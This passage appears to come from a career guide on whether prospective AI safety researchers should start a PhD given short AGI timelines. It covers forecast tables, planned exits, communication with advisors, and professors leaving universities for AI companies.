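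Those leaders now expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it might take five to ten years, but Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. His colleague Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Researchers outside the companies disagree with each other. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 of them, in which 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and about half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

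Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best argument against the shortest timelines. On real work inside OpenAI and Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. Estimates from benchmarks were more than 30 times longer. Replacing a PhD student would require AI to handle projects that last months. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

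| Forecast | Milestone | Where a student who starts in autumn 2027 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | In the first term, or not yet enrolled |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Finishing the first year |
| Hassabis, October | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | In the first, second or third year |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder in mid-2030 | Finishing the third year |
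| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 18 years past graduation |

Forecasts can also change direction within a single PhD. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows Kokotajlo and Lifland moving their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it fails either when AI arrives in 2027 or when AI takes longer. A PhD that the student can leave, on a topic that is useful from the first year, does better than most plans in both cases.

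### Does a five-year PhD still pay off?

Gleave thinks it typically takes about five years to become a research lead. A PhD therefore looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but someone who expects it in ten still has about five years to use the training. The commenter who thought tripling the quality of someone's research could justify a PhD added that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. But the commenter also thought people motivated by existential risk generally shouldn't do PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

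In the earlier made-up comparison, the student who trained first would take seven and a half years to catch up with the one who started safety work at once. The next table gives the date after which a PhD that starts in autumn 2027 comes out ahead. If transformative AI arrives before then, starting work immediately would have been better.

| Share of the PhD spent on safety | Quality triples | Quality rises by half |
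|---|---|---|
| None | Spring 2035 | Autumn 2042 |
| Half | Start of 2034 | Autumn 2037 |
| All | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2032 |

The bottom row is the same in both columns because a student who works on safety throughout loses nothing by being enrolled. Under the institute's median, enrolling is better than not enrolling even in the worst case in the table. Under the November forecast, it is not better in any case, and even a student who spends all five years on safety only does as well as someone who never enrolled. Anyone with short timelines should therefore look for an advisor who will allow safety work from the start.

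The table makes a PhD look worse than it should, because it assumes that the student could get a safety job instead, and many can't. The former student in Germany, who mostly argues against PhDs, acknowledges that a place on a mid-to-high-tier programme is often easier to get than a job at a safety organisation or a leading company. For someone without a job offer, the realistic alternative may be independent research on short grants, with no advisor and less security.

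It also assumes that human research loses all its value when transformative AI arrives. People who can judge research may become more valuable for a while, since someone has to check what AI systems produce. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that originally had more than 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to Inc. Russia, it passed the main independent technical checks within a week, but mathematicians still have to understand it.

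### A PhD as an option

Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that people should apply even if they aren't sure they want a PhD. He estimates that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, and that most programmes charge around $80 per application. Someone who applies in December 2026 doesn't have to decide until about September 2027, when they will know much more about whether the November forecast is coming true. Someone who doesn't apply then can't normally start until autumn 2028.

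He makes the same argument about the degree itself, saying that students can leave if the PhD goes badly, a better opportunity comes up, or they decide that AI timelines are short and they could have more influence elsewhere. He was himself unsure when he applied and for much of the following year, then became quite excited about going, though he still thought he might not.

Leaving can be harder for international students. One reader of his post pointed out that higher education is among the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work in the United States. A student who came for that reason may lose the right to stay by leaving the programme, unless the new employer can sponsor a visa quickly. For any student, leaving after two years is often better than leaving after 18 months, because many American programmes award a master's degree to students who have finished the required courses.

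The benefit of leaving for a safety job may also be smaller than it looks. The former student in Germany notes that a safety organisation would otherwise hire someone else who cares about safety, while a PhD place might have gone to someone with no interest in it. Staying may therefore add a safety researcher where leaving would not. Leaving still makes sense if the student is much better suited to the job than the next candidate, or if the PhD had nothing to do with safety.

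A leave of absence avoids part of this trade-off. A student who takes six or twelve months off to work at a company or nonprofit can find out whether the job is better than the PhD and return if it isn't. Universities set their own limits on leave, and a funder may stop paying during it, so the student should ask both before accepting a job.

### A planned exit in Germany

Before starting, the former student in Germany committed to reconsidering at a set point whether the PhD was still the right choice, and to being prepared to leave if it wasn't. By then, the student was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed the work would have an impact. The student left and says the decision turned out great.

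The early commitment helped because quitting is emotionally difficult. According to the former student, many people who should quit stay because quitting feels like failing, letting others down or taking a huge risk. A student who has already planned a review only has to go through with it, while one who hasn't can easily put off the decision every month to wait for the next paper.

This is one person's account, and people who regret leaving a PhD may be less keen to write about it. One reader replied that effective altruists shouldn't recommend dropping out of research degrees, because a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for someone without a PhD. The reader agreed that many people drift into a PhD because the university is familiar, and recommended that they take a normal job first to find out whether they are really interested in research. The former student suggests trying an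 internship or fellowship before enrolling, for much the same reason.

A student starting in autumn 2027 could schedule a review for summer 2029 and write down the conditions for leaving in advance, so that they are harder to reinterpret later. For example, the student might decide to leave if they have met their advisor fewer than ten times in the past year, spent less than a quarter of their time on safety, or received a job offer that two safety researchers they trust consider more useful. The review should also not fall close to conference decisions, since a rejection can make a good PhD look hopeless for a week or two.

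### What to tell the advisor, and when

Chughtai warns that leaving might upset the advisor and harm the safety community. Advisors spend the most time on students in the first two years and get most of the papers later, so a student who leaves after two years has received the training but produced few papers. On a British studentship at the 2026–27 minimum rates, a student who leaves after 18 months has cost about £40,600 in stipend and fees.

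Chughtai recommends that students who have an offer tell the advisor about any real possibility that they won't start. They should also say when they will decide, so that the advisor can offer the place to someone else. Once the PhD begins, the student can fairly mention the planned review and ask which commitments on the advisor's grants depend on the student staying. An advisor who knows about the review can avoid making the student the only person who understands a three-year project. Some advisors might invest less in a student who talks about leaving, but an advisor who reacts badly to a review two years away would probably react much worse to an unexpected departure.

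Students don't need to report every doubt, but they should tell their advisor once they are seriously applying for jobs, partly because employers will probably want a reference from the advisor. The timing also affects how soon the advisor can replace them, because American programmes mostly take applications in December for the following autumn. A professor who hears in November 2028 that a student is leaving can recruit a replacement for autumn 2029, while one who hears in May 2029 may have to wait until autumn 2030.

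Before leaving, the student should agree on which papers they will finish, hand over code and data in a state that somebody else can use, and settle who will be first author if another student completes the work. This is worth a month of the student's time, because skipping it could lose them a reference.

### When the professor joins a company

AI companies hired several university researchers in 2026. In July, Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta's superintelligence lab, and Bo Li of the University of Illinois also moved to Meta. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. These cases come from 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarises reporting by The Information, a technology news site. One of Koyejo's PhD students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. It wasn't clear in July whether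 Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. The summary doesn't cover who now supervises his students or Jain's, or who pays them.

Professors who work on AI safety have a particular reason to leave universities. Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind for the data, compute and budget that safety research on the most capable models requires, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The advisor who best understands a safety student's topic may therefore be the most likely to leave.

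An advisor's leave often becomes permanent. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies not to come back, because it would be hard to give up a company's resources to work with poorly equipped graduate students. A study of American AI researchers found that about 70% of those who moved to companies were still there five years later. Even an advisor who returns on time can be away while the student does much of the thesis. If a student starts in autumn 2027 and the advisor takes two years' leave from August 2029, the advisor will be away for the student's third and fourth years.

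Nobody publishes the chance that a given advisor will leave. If 3% of AI professors left each year, which is a guess, a student on a five-year PhD would have about a 14% chance of losing their advisor. At 5%, the chance would be about 23%. The risk is higher with young professors, since researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones. An applicant may have to choose between the extra time a new professor can give and a better chance of having the same advisor in year four.

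Universities and funders have different rules for this, and the student should ask the department's graduate office before it happens. These are the most likely arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who supervises | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor goes on leave but keeps the student | The professor, usually with less time | The existing grant, if the university and funder agree | The company may restrict what the professor can discuss or publish |
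| Another professor takes over | The new advisor | The new advisor's grant, or a teaching post | The new advisor may want a different topic |
| The professor stays on as co-advisor or committee member | A new main advisor, with help from the professor | The department or the new advisor | Needs the university's approval |
| The student follows the professor to the company | A manager | The company | The student may never finish the thesis |

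American research grants usually go to the university, so the money doesn't automatically leave with the professor. But somebody else has to run the project, and if nobody in the department can, the grant may end. Stanford expects faculty to keep students funded while they make reasonable progress, so a student there has a good case for asking the department for help. In Germany the university normally employs the student, so the contract should run until its end date, although the next holder of the chair may have no interest in the topic. Students at a training centre are in a better position because the centre holds the money. Fellows who can keep their funding when they change advisors, like the 2024 Buterin fellows, are also in a better position.

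Money is probably easier to replace than supervision. A safety professor who leaves a department of 50 may have been the only person there who could judge a theory of impact. Advisors who leave but stay involved may also have less to offer. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), which draws on an article in The Atlantic, reports an estimated 65% fall in publications among researchers who leave academia for industry. It also mentions cancelled courses and fewer chances for students to work with leading researchers. Some observers hope professors will return with new skills, but that would be too late for most current students.

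Students can prepare for an advisor's departure by asking, before they accept an offer, whether the professor has leave planned, and by choosing a second advisor in the first year. A second advisor who has read two drafts can take over in a month, while someone new to the project might need half a year to understand it. If the professor announces a move, the student should ask for a written statement of who will sign forms, read chapters and write references, and how many hours a month the professor can still give. The professor should also write a reference letter before starting the new job.

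A professor's move to a company can help a student who has written most of the thesis, because the former advisor can provide an internship or a job and, if the university allows it, sit on the committee. The same move might delay a second-year student by a year.

### Do advisors avoid students who might leave?

A professor who has lost two safety students to AI companies may hesitate before taking a third. Chughtai seems to mean something like this when he warns of bad effects on the safety community, but he gives no example of an advisor who turned someone down for this reason. The evidence for this is anecdotal at best, and testing it would require surveying professors or comparing the dropout rates of safety students and other AI students.

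The effect may not be large. Students in every area of AI get offers from companies, and Chughtai thinks the problem comes from people who readily change course to pursue their goals, and isn't unique to safety. Many advisors also know that a student who leaves for a good job can still help the group with contacts and internships. The effect could be stronger among the hundred or so professors on the safety lists, because their applicants are the most likely to have short timelines, although these professors are also the most likely to sympathise.

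An applicant who tells a professor that AI will transform the world in 2028 and then asks for funding until 2032 can expect to be asked why a PhD that long makes sense. A good answer is that forecasts disagree by decades, that the proposed project would produce something useful within a year, and that the applicant intends to finish unless something specific changes, which they should be able to name.
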